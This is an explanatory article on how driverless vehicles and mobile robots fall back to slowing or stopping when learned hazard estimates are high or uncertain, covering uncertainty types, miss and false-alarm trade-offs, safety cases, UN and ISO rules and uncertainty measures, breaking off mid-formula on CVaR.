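# Conservative fallback when a robot or vehicle is unsure of its learned hazard estimates

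## What a learned hazard signal is and what falling back means

Driverless vehicles and mobile robots use machine learning to estimate danger. A neural network trained on recorded examples converts camera images or laser scans into a number, such as the chance of a collision, the difficulty of the ground ahead, or the probability that a shape by the kerb is a person. A learned hazard signal is a number of this kind that indicates how dangerous it is to continue. Because the signal is sometimes wrong, designers often add a conservative fallback, a more cautious behaviour used when the signal is high or the estimate behind it is uncertain. The vehicle slows down, leaves more room, asks a person or stops. This reduces its exposure to hazards but also slows its progress, and a delivery robot that stops too often makes few deliveries.

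A hypothetical driverless shuttle, with illustrative numbers throughout, drives through a town at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Each month its fleet meets 100,000 ambiguous objects, shapes that might be a bin bag or a crouching child. Of these, 1,000 are real hazards and 99,000 are harmless things such as litter and shadows. The shuttle's operational design domain is the set of streets, weather conditions and hours its designers built it for.

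### One decision, from sensor to brakes

*Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop in which a robot works. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, models use the measurements to select an action, a controller computes commands, and motors or brakes carry them out. The sensors then measure the result.

Suppose the shuttle approaches a low, dark shape near the kerb. Its cameras record colour and outline, its lidar (a scanner that times laser pulses) measures distance, and its radar measures speed. A network combines these into a probability that the shape is a person, perhaps with a measure of its uncertainty. A rule called the gate then compares the hazard signal, or its uncertainty, with a threshold to determine whether normal driving may continue. If the signal is above the threshold, the gate trips and the shuttle brakes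 to walking pace. On the next pass round the loop, the shuttle is closer, the lidar returns more points from the object, and the probability may become clearly high or low.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a gate used in the company's commercial robotaxi service. A separate onboard validation layer checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is itself AI-based, so the quality of its own estimates is also in question. If a safeguard and the system it guards rely on the same camera, a splash of mud can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

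### Perception outputs and learned costs

Some hazard signals are perception outputs, which describe the world, such as whether an object is a person, how far away it is and how fast it is moving. Judging danger takes a further step, since a vehicle should brake for a person two metres ahead in its lane but not for one 40 metres away on the pavement. Engineers can check a perception output against a recording, for example by looking to see whether the object was a person. The probability that comes with the output needs its own check because, as *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) warns, a classifier's stated probability may not match how often the classifier is right. A classifier is calibrated when the two match.

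A learned cost skips the naming of things and rates how bad it would be to cross a patch of ground, follow a path or take an action. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, built such a system for a full-size all-terrain vehicle. Laser scans and camera images feed a map that covers a square of 100 metres around the vehicle. A network then gives each 40-centimetre cell of the ground plan a cost, C, and a highest safe speed, S. A planner tries out many possible paths and picks the one with the lowest total:

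total = Σ [C(x) + K₁ · 1(speed > S(x))] + K₂ · (distance left to the goal)

The sum runs over the points x along the path. The K₁ term applies only where the vehicle would exceed a cell's speed limit, and K₁ is practically infinite, so the planner rejects any such path. In contrast, the planner will accept some of the cost C in exchange for ending up nearer the goal, and no single value of C makes the vehicle stop.

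Inverse reinforcement learning learns the costs from recordings of expert driving, without hand labels, by adjusting them until the lowest-cost path resembles the one the expert drove. The costs therefore have no unit, and a cost of 7 can't be right or wrong in the way an estimate of 20 metres can. It is only higher than a cost of 5. Before setting a threshold on a cost, engineers must find out what happens to vehicles on ground with that cost. Predicted probabilities of failure share features of both families. They rate an action, as a cost does, but engineers can compare them with how often the robot fails.

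### Noise and lack of experience

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, divide the uncertainty of an estimate into two kinds. One, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the observations. Their network for labelling road scenes showed more of it along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, where the network has only a few pixels to go on. More training data cannot make those pixels clearer. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes the unpredictable movements of other road users as at least partly aleatoric.

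Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience. The all-terrain vehicle faced it when it met a set of traffic cones on the trail, because its training data contained no cones. The cones were an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data from which the model learned. The basic version of the system underestimated the hazard and planned a path straight through them. But the network gives each cell a spread of possible hazard values, and Triest and colleagues also ran a version whose planner used the average of the highest values in that spread. In that version, the cones received a high hazard value and the vehicle went round them through the grass. Over a course of about 1.4 km, collisions fell from two to none and average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second. Two collisions are very little evidence, and the result might have been reversed with a different set of unfamiliar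 objects.

Kendall and Gal argue that a noise estimate alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. In one of their road scenes, the network failed to find the footpath. Its epistemic uncertainty was high there but its aleatoric uncertainty, the noise estimate, was not, so a gate that used only the noise estimate would have let the vehicle continue.

Unfamiliar ground may also be safe. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) treats unfamiliar ground and bad ground as related but distinct, and its map stores epistemic uncertainty in a separate layer before combining it with the terrain estimates. A four-legged robot may have enough experience to rate a bog as bad with confidence, yet be uncertain about a rubber mat that would support it because it has never walked on one. With separate layers, an engineer can set how much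 caution each calls for without retraining the network.

The two kinds of uncertainty are less cleanly divided than their names suggest. *Position* (2025), a critique written with language-model agents in mind, considers a learner with only two candidate models left, which contradict each other with complete certainty. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty that is not noise can survive any amount of data from ordinary operation, yet be removed by a single observation of another kind. This is a problem for the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, and it means that collecting more miles does not always help. For example, a shuttle that passes the road side of a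 hoarding every day gathers no evidence about what is behind it, though one look from the pavement would settle the matter.

The distinction still matters when choosing a fallback, because a distant blur usually gets clearer as the shuttle slowly approaches it, while an unfamiliar object may be just as unfamiliar at five metres as at fifty.

### The ladder from slowing to stopping

Fallbacks range from least to most conservative. The least conservative is to continue at a lower speed, which gives the vehicle time to take another look. The next is to keep wider margins or take a route around the ground it is unsure about. After that, a simpler controller takes over, or the vehicle asks a person what to do. The most conservative fallback is to stop.

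Even the mildest form of fallback involves awkward choices. Triest and colleagues' planner gradually gives more weight to bad outcomes when the vehicle drives fast and less when it drives slowly, so that the vehicle does not get stuck. This is sensible if the vehicle is slow because the planner is too cautious, but if it is slow because the ground is hazardous, the rule reduces caution in the wrong place.

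Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list proposals for the middle of the ladder. One is a restricted operational design domain, in which a vehicle with reduced abilities may keep driving, for instance more slowly in freezing weather. They are less hopeful about the rung that relies on a human. The remote operator they describe takes over after the vehicle has stopped, may be responsible for several vehicles, and must act suddenly after a long stretch with little to do. They think such an operator is rather likely to make mistakes. An operator advising a moving vehicle would have the same difficulties and less time.

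The stopped state at the top of the ladder is called the minimal risk condition. The industry standard SAE J3016, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The UN regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. The responsible UN forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle rules.

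A vehicle can stop in several ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which the vehicle ends up fully stopped with the parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking spot. The best option depends on what has gone wrong and where. In examples from BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault steers to the hard shoulder and stops gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may have to stop at once. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such end states to match the different ways a system can degrade.

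No fallback is safe by definition. Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk condition is only the state with the least risk in the current situation, which can still be too much risk. A shuttle that halts in its lane just past a blind bend has reached a stable, stopped condition, but a van may run into it.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real hazard for which the gate triggers the fallback too late or not at all. For example, it is a miss if the shuttle's gate trips only when the child is one metre ahead. A false alarm is a fallback when there was no hazard.

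Ignoring lateness for now, suppose the shuttle falls back whenever its hazard signal s is at or above a threshold t. The miss rate is the share of real hazards with s below t, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects with s at or above t. Lowering t can never raise the miss rate or reduce the false-alarm rate, because every object that was at or above the old threshold is still above the new one. If every hazard scored higher than every harmless object, a threshold between them would produce no errors. With ambiguous objects the scores overlap, so every threshold produces misses, false alarms or both.

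The trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on how rare hazards are. In the illustrative fleet, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches 10 more real hazards a month, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point causes 990 more needless fallbacks. Accepting that trade seems worthwhile if each fallback means four seconds at walking pace, but much less so if each is a dead stop with a lorry behind.

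Field robots face the same tradeoff between risk and route length. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), weighting uncertainty more heavily changes the planned path from short and risky to long and cautious, and a cruder signal based on terrain roughness rules out ground the robot could cross. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports a learned cost map that is too cautious where grass turns to brush, which makes routes somewhat longer.

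All this holds for a fixed signal, but a better signal can reduce both errors at once. Triest and colleagues tested one system that was not trained to fill gaps in its map. It averaged 4.33 metres per second, with one collision and four interventions by the safety operator. The cautious version of their full system was faster, averaging 4.49 metres per second, with no collisions and one intervention. The counts are again tiny, but this is what we would expect when the scores of hazards and harmless objects overlap less.

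### Safety cases, broken parts and systems that are not good enough

A safety case is the document that supports the decision about whether the resulting mixture of misses and false alarms is acceptable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the UN rules, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. It has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each, and a list of assumptions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* states the claim about a learned component as a contract in which every input that meets the assumptions produces an output that meets a guarantee, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. Since a learned model always makes some errors, the safety case has to show that breaches of the contract are rare enough.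 For the shuttle, the assumptions would include the town, the weather and the mix of objects on its streets. If that mix changes, the evidence may no longer support the claim.

Functional safety deals with harm caused by faults, such as a lidar losing power or a software bug freezing the process that runs the gate. Its main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448, deals with harm that occurs when nothing is broken. For example, the sensors and the network may all work as designed, yet the network gives a child crouching in a dark raincoat the score of a bin bag. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains that, in ISO 21448's model, a weakness stays dormant in the system until a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes it. Engineers try to find as many of these conditions as they can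 and make them safe, and to reduce the number that remain unknown. A spare copy of the computer protects against a power failure but doesn't prevent the error about the child, because an identical network makes the same mistake.

The gate can fail in both ways. A crash in its process is a fault that a self-test can detect. But if the gate runs perfectly and the uncertainty estimate is low for an object unlike anything in the training data, every self-test passes and the shuttle continues at 10 metres per second.

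## Stating what the safety case has to show

The shuttle's safety case has to show that using this hazard signal to trigger the fallback keeps the risk of harm acceptable throughout the shuttle's operational design domain. A self-test can confirm that the gate is running, but no single test could establish this larger claim.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In the standard notation, a goal at the top branches into sub-goals until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

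### Five claims and what would defeat them

The shuttle's tree has five branches under the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would count | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards raise the signal | Scores for known hazards on the shuttle's own streets, split by type, light and weather | A kind of hazard that keeps scoring low, such as a crouching child in dark clothes |
| The gate fires early enough | Distance to the hazard when the gate trips, compared with the stopping distance on wet and dry roads | Trips that come too late for braking to prevent the crash |
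| The fallback is safer than continuing | Crashes and near misses for both choices in matched situations | Places or faults that make stopping the more dangerous choice |
| Fallbacks are rare enough not to create their own risk | Needless fallbacks per hour, and how the traffic behind reacted | Rear-end conflicts, blocked ambulances, staff who start to override the gate |
| Someone checks the assumptions in service | Records of fallbacks and of a sample of objects the shuttle drove past, and a person with the power to suspend service | New streets, sensors or software that nobody compares with the original evidence |

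Overall accuracy is poor evidence that hazards raise the signal. In the illustrative fleet, a signal that never rose would be correct for 99,000 of the 100,000 ambiguous objects, or 99%.

Detection rates can also include detections that come too late. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a test vehicle that brakes at up to 2.86 metres per second squared, so it needs about 22 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If a gate trips 15 metres from a stopped car, a table of detections counts that as a success, but the vehicle still hits the car at about 22 km/h, even if it brakes at once.

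Whether stopping is safer than continuing depends on where the vehicle is. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a motorway that reads a sign correctly but misjudges the sign's location. The sign applies only to traffic leaving at the junction, but the vehicle stops abruptly on the main carriageway, where it may cause an accident. Evidence from quiet town streets would not show whether stopping is safe in this case.

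A short calculation shows how the claims fit together. Let m be the miss rate, counting late trips as misses, and f the false-alarm rate. Let a be the chance of a crash when the shuttle misses a real hazard, b the chance when it falls back in time, and c the chance that a needless fallback causes a crash. If all crashes are equally severe, the expected number each month in the illustrative fleet is

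1,000 × [m × a + (1 − m) × b] + 99,000 × f × c

With no gate it would be 1,000 × a. The gate therefore reduces crashes only if

1,000 × (1 − m) × (a − b) > 99,000 × f × c

The left side is the harm that timely fallbacks prevent, and the right side is the harm that needless ones cause. Suppose the shuttle falls back for one harmless object in ten. It would then make 9,900 needless fallbacks a month and at most 1,000 useful ones, so a needless fallback must add less than about a tenth of the risk that a useful one removes. Passing this test shows only that the gate is better than no gate, and the total harm may still be too high. All the numbers apply to last month's streets, so the tree also needs a branch about checks in service.

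Developers sometimes offer the sentence "it stops when unsure" in place of this argument. That describes a mechanism but gives no evidence that the shuttle is safe, so a reviewer has reason to ask for some. A shuttle with this mechanism can still fail on every branch of the argument. It may classify a child as a bin bag with high confidence, or register uncertainty only at five metres. It may stop just past a blind bend, or stop for every puddle. It may work well until the town changes its street lighting.

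### From a crash rate to a perception requirement

The top-level claim in a safety case is about crashes, while the tests that support it are usually about images. Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety cases left the two unconnected. For instance, a template by Bloomfield and colleagues included a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector finds the traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues had worked out the connection for one simple driving scenario, and Salay and colleagues turned it into a general method for perception components.

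The method treats acceptable risk as a budget. It starts with γ, the highest acceptable probability that any given moment of driving is a crash caused by a perception error. Engineers share γ out among the dangerous situations they know of, such as a stopped car ahead, and keep a reserve for those they have not thought of. For each known situation i, the share must satisfy

γᵢ ≥ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

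Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is how often that situation includes a run of errors long enough to be dangerous, and the crash rate is how often such a run ends in a crash. The calculation assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

The reserve is the hardest part to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest using a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, which leaves 0.6% for the unknown. They note that this assumes data on human crashes can be applied to driverless vehicles. That assumption is doubtful for a vehicle with a fallback, because it may stop in a traffic lane when it cannot identify an object such as a carrier bag, which human drivers rarely do.

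The worked example is a stopped car ahead. In the worst case found through physics and simulation, the vehicle crashes if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. The vehicle's tracker keeps track of a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The detector must therefore miss the car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash, and an approach lasts at most 55 frames. Engineers can then replace a vague demand for good detection with a testable requirement that the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames stay below a stated bound.

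Salay and colleagues tested a lidar-based detector on recordings of daytime driving in a small German city. They counted a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
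| Contribution to the combined bound | 11% | 89% |

The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so this amounts to about one crash in 125 hours of driving. The true rate is probably much lower, because the calculation assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every 14 misses. But a safety case can claim only what its evidence supports, and no regulator should accept one crash in 125 hours.

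Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. If the detector were tested on as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and its miss rate stayed the same, the bound would fall by almost nine-tenths with no change to the detector. An overall accuracy score would not show that the problem is the shortage of crowded frames.

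The weakest step is the assumption that misses are independent, so that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. Salay and colleagues accept that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in a thousand were of this kind (an invented figure), the probability of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 0.1%, ten times the combined bound of about 0.01%. The shuttle's engineers should therefore count missed objects rather than missed frames, because if the network misses an unusual object once, it will probably keep missing it until the shuttle hits it.

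The gate adds one more factor to the breakdown, the probability that it fails to trip in time given that the main perception system is already wrong. Engineers have to estimate this probability from cases in which the perception system failed, rather than from the gate's average performance, because the gate and the perception system may share a camera or training data.

AMLAS, a later method that Paterson and colleagues present, includes the same translation in a longer process with six stages. Engineers first define the role of the learned component and its surroundings, then turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the component. They then justify the data, the training, the tests on unseen inputs and finally the installation in the vehicle. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. For example, if tests show that the component breaks a requirement in certain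 conditions, they may tighten the requirement and collect more data. AMLAS mainly covers models that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service, so a shuttle that retrained itself overnight would need a further argument.

Newer designs are harder to divide into components. A paper that Japan submitted to the UN working group in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), discusses end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. Such a system may have no separate detector that engineers could assign a miss rate to. Japan's paper proposes identifying the issues first and then considering whether the rules need specific requirements. Until then, a separate gate with a measurable output may be one of the few parts of such a vehicle that a requirement of this kind can apply to.

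### The UN rules and what they leave to the manufacturer

The UN held two votes on identical rules in June 2026, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept vehicles approved in one another's countries. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition of approvals.

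Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated it to governments on 30 July as a draft that becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's parties object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, later than the date given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which was a month after the vote. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must give written reasons if it cannot.

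Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests, a safety case, a data recorder and a process for monitoring vehicles in service. The safety case has to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The driving requirements are qualitative and include no numerical limits, as Sidley noted of the draft. For example, the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision". According to UN News, the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. None of these requirements gives a value for γ, so the manufacturer has to propose one and defend it.

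The rules also specify only when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, not how it should get there or where it should end up, according to a guidance proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that a vehicle leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. The manufacturer would still have to show that the fallback is safer than continuing.

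Governments are already discussing amendments. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed that a vehicle should abandon a handover and fall back to a minimal risk condition if its user is not suitably engaged when time runs out. A British paper raised possible new requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support does not arrive, a case that matters for any fallback that consists of asking a person for help.

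### Reports of stops in unsafe places

Regulators will learn about bad fallbacks partly from the reports that manufacturers must file. The draft of Regulation No. 185 required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach a minimal risk condition that was necessary. In April 2026, SAE, the engineering society, pointed out that the draft did not require a report when the vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises these comments. If a shuttle had stopped just past a blind bend, its manufacturer would not have had to report it under that item.

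The gap probably remained after adoption, though this is unconfirmed. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the June changes mentions fallback requirements and data recording but not the list of reportable events. In September 2026, a British paper still listed reporting after a vehicle has reached its stopped state as a matter to address.

Another item on the list may cover some of these stops. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would report systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements. A pattern of stops in bad places might qualify, though a single stop that hurt nobody might not. SAE has also proposed, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That would spare regulators many trivial reports, but the manufacturer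 would presumably do the analysis. The shuttle's operator can avoid the problem by recording the location of every stop and judging each one, whether or not the law requires it.

### National rules and voluntary standards

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The United States had no comparable federal regulation when Sidley compared the two in March 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced by Representative Bob Latta in February 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. It would also expand NHTSA's authority over driverless vehicles and replace state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and lists the safety case as a possible chapter. It will take comments until at least the end of July 2027.

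Voluntary standards go into more detail. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case covering the whole product and lists topics it must address, but sets no acceptable crash rate. ISO 21448 involves searching for conditions that expose weaknesses in a system working without faults, which mostly produces evidence on whether hazards raise the signal. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and extends the safety argument to matters such as training data.

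Robot makers instead grade each safety function by how rarely it fails. ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels for the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. Each corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

| Performance level | PFH_D | About one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
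| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Designers choose the level a function needs by asking how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. To reach that level, the function must meet the numerical requirement and the standard's requirements for circuit structure, fault detection and protection against common-cause failures. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses these levels. Its 2011 edition set level d as the default for a robot's safety functions, and the 2025 revision specifies requirements for each function. ISO 10218 does not cover delivery robots on pavements, though their designers may borrow the levels.

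Salay and colleagues' bound of one crash in 125 hours is 80 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that level a allows. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a dangerous failure need not lead to a crash and the bound was deliberately pessimistic. A more basic problem is that engineers usually calculate PFH_D from the failure rates of parts such as relays and sensors. A gate on certified hardware can therefore earn level d for its electronics even though the calculation leaves out errors in the learned signal.

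### Who gets to read the argument

The UN rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, as the co-chair of their drafting group explained in a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense because a fixed test covers a few situations, and a manufacturer can tune a learned system to pass it. A safety case can adapt to different vehicles and towns, and it exposes assumptions that a pass mark would hide. In Salay and colleagues' example, the safety argument revealed how much depended on 67 frames, which the detector's score did not show.

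The objection to a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it, choosing the claims, selecting the evidence and deciding when to stop looking for problems. This has gone wrong in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An operator whose shuttles have driven a million kilometres without an incident could easily make the same mistake.

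How much this matters depends on who else reads the safety case. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a regulator may never see the safety case unless a law or an investigation demands it. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority has to assess it, and Sidley expected authorities to be able to require demonstrations, audits or further tests. However, the other countries in the agreement accept that authority's judgement, so one weak assessment could put a vehicle on the roads of many countries. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from elsewhere, and the United Kingdom replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it.

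The assessment rules are also unfinished. A British paper of September 2026 found that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. An authority that receives the shuttle's safety case may have to decide what would count against a claim. The manufacturer can make that easier by writing down what would defeat each claim before the test results come in.

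## Choosing a hazard signal and a measure of its uncertainty

The shuttle's safety case includes the claim that real hazards raise the signal. Whether engineers can support that claim depends on what the signal measures. Many available signals measure doubt or unfamiliarity, and engineers use them because danger often accompanies both.

### Uncertainty, novelty and danger

The uncertainty of an estimate is the range of answers that the model's data and training leave open. The novelty of an input is how far it lies from the model's training examples. Danger is the chance of harm if the vehicle continues, weighted by how bad the harm would be, and it depends on the world and on what the vehicle is about to do. The three often rise together, but each can occur without the others, as in these invented cases.

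| What the shuttle meets | Uncertain? | Novel? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scrap on the road that could be a leaf or a crisp packet, both common in the training data | Yes | No | No |
| A giant inflatable flamingo in a front garden, which the network confidently labels as a harmless object | No | Yes | No |
| A crouching child whose image closely matches the bin bags in the training data, and which the network confidently labels as one | No | No | Yes |

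The network mistakes the child for a bin bag, and its uncertainty is low, so an uncertainty gate misses the error. Engineers could lower the threshold until the gate flags the child, but then it would also flag every real bin bag.

Confident errors are common in practice. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) tested a monitor that compares a robot's successive plans and raises an alarm when they keep changing. This works well for erratic behaviour, but the monitor caught only 44% of failures in which the robot stuck to a consistent plan, for example when it put an object in the wrong place. Adding a vision-language model, which answered questions about a video of the task, raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. It helped because it assessed the robot's progress rather than its confidence. However, GPT-4o, the 2024 model used in some of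 the tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. That delay is acceptable for a stalled robot arm, but the shuttle would travel 140 metres in that time.

### Predicted variance

A network that predicts a number, such as the distance to an object, can have another output for the variance σ², its expected squared error. A common training method gives the network this penalty for each example:

(error)² / 2σ² + log σ

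A larger σ reduces the penalty for a big error but increases it for a small one, so the average penalty is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error on similar examples. One pass through one network produces both the estimate and σ, so this measure takes little compute. σ responds to noise, such as the blur on a distant object.

Its weakness is that the penalty applies only to training examples. Training does not determine σ for an object unlike any of them, so σ may be small. *RAPT* (2026), which describes a monitor for humanoid robots, points out that learned controllers can keep acting confidently in such situations. Its monitor runs a separate model of normal behaviour alongside the controller and checks how far the robot departs from that behaviour.

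When a controller chooses actions by random sampling, engineers can use the variance of the samples as a signal. In Agia's simulated trials of two robots closing a box, this signal caught only 26% of failures. In a pushing task, the variance was a poor guide because it could also be high in successful runs when there were several good ways to push.

### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Where the data settles the answer, the networks should agree, and elsewhere they may not. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measure the disagreement in a way that leaves out noise:

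disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two of the shuttle's networks each give a 50% chance that a shape is a person. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, as does their average, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty counts as noise. If one network gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

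Seo and colleagues compared the measures on a simulated car that had to avoid a region it had never entered in training. The monitor based on predicted variance correctly classified 88% of unsafe states and 78% of safe states. With disagreement, the figures were 95% and 93%. With a simpler ensemble measure, the spread of the networks' average predictions, they were 97% and 88%. Both ensemble measures were clearly better than predicted variance, but the choice between them mattered less than the threshold. When the researchers loosened the threshold for disagreement by 0.3, the monitor correctly classified only 43% of unsafe states.

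When the members of an ensemble share a mistake, for example because their common training data contains no children in dark raincoats, their agreement makes the estimate look more certain than it is. An ensemble also needs more computing power than a single model. To reduce the computation, Seo and colleagues trained a set of small networks to imitate the main model, but they acknowledge that the small networks may not reflect the main model's true uncertainty.

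### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score measures novelty directly. Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, built one for robots driving off-road. Their network predicts traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. A density model then estimates how common the network's internal description of a patch of ground was in the training data. They rescale this density p to a confidence score:

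g = (p − lowest p in training) / (highest p in training − lowest p in training)

With a threshold of zero, the robot avoids only ground whose description is rarer than anything in its training data. This reduced the number of times a person had to step in during outdoor tests.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to scores of this family that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A network that separates cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, and if an aeroplane happens to have one of those features, the network may confidently label it as a dog. They found that larger models, more data and better measures of epistemic uncertainty did not remove the problem, because the network never learned to tell whether an input is familiar. A shuttle network that separates people from litter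 could have the same trouble with a mobility scooter. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on unexpected road hazards, cites a benchmark of city scenes in which finding unexpected objects through model uncertainty was far from solved.

Even a perfect novelty score would raise false alarms, because a robot can often cope with unfamiliar things. In Agia's box-closing trials, the robots succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Scores based on how closely the camera images resembled familiar ones flagged all of these successes as failures.

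Where engineers apply the score also matters. A predictive model that starts from an unfamiliar situation may generate an ordinary-looking future. When Seo and colleagues scored only the predicted state in the simulated car task, their monitor recognised 56% of unsafe states. When they scored the state together with the action, it recognised 87%.

### Terrain costs that weigh the worst outcomes

The learned terrain costs described earlier can include a spread of possible values for each patch of ground, and a planner has to reduce that spread to one number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain why neither the average nor the worst case is a good choice. Using the average neglects rare disasters, while planning for the worst case rules out nearly every action because almost any drive could end in a crash.

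Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. For a random cost Z,

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

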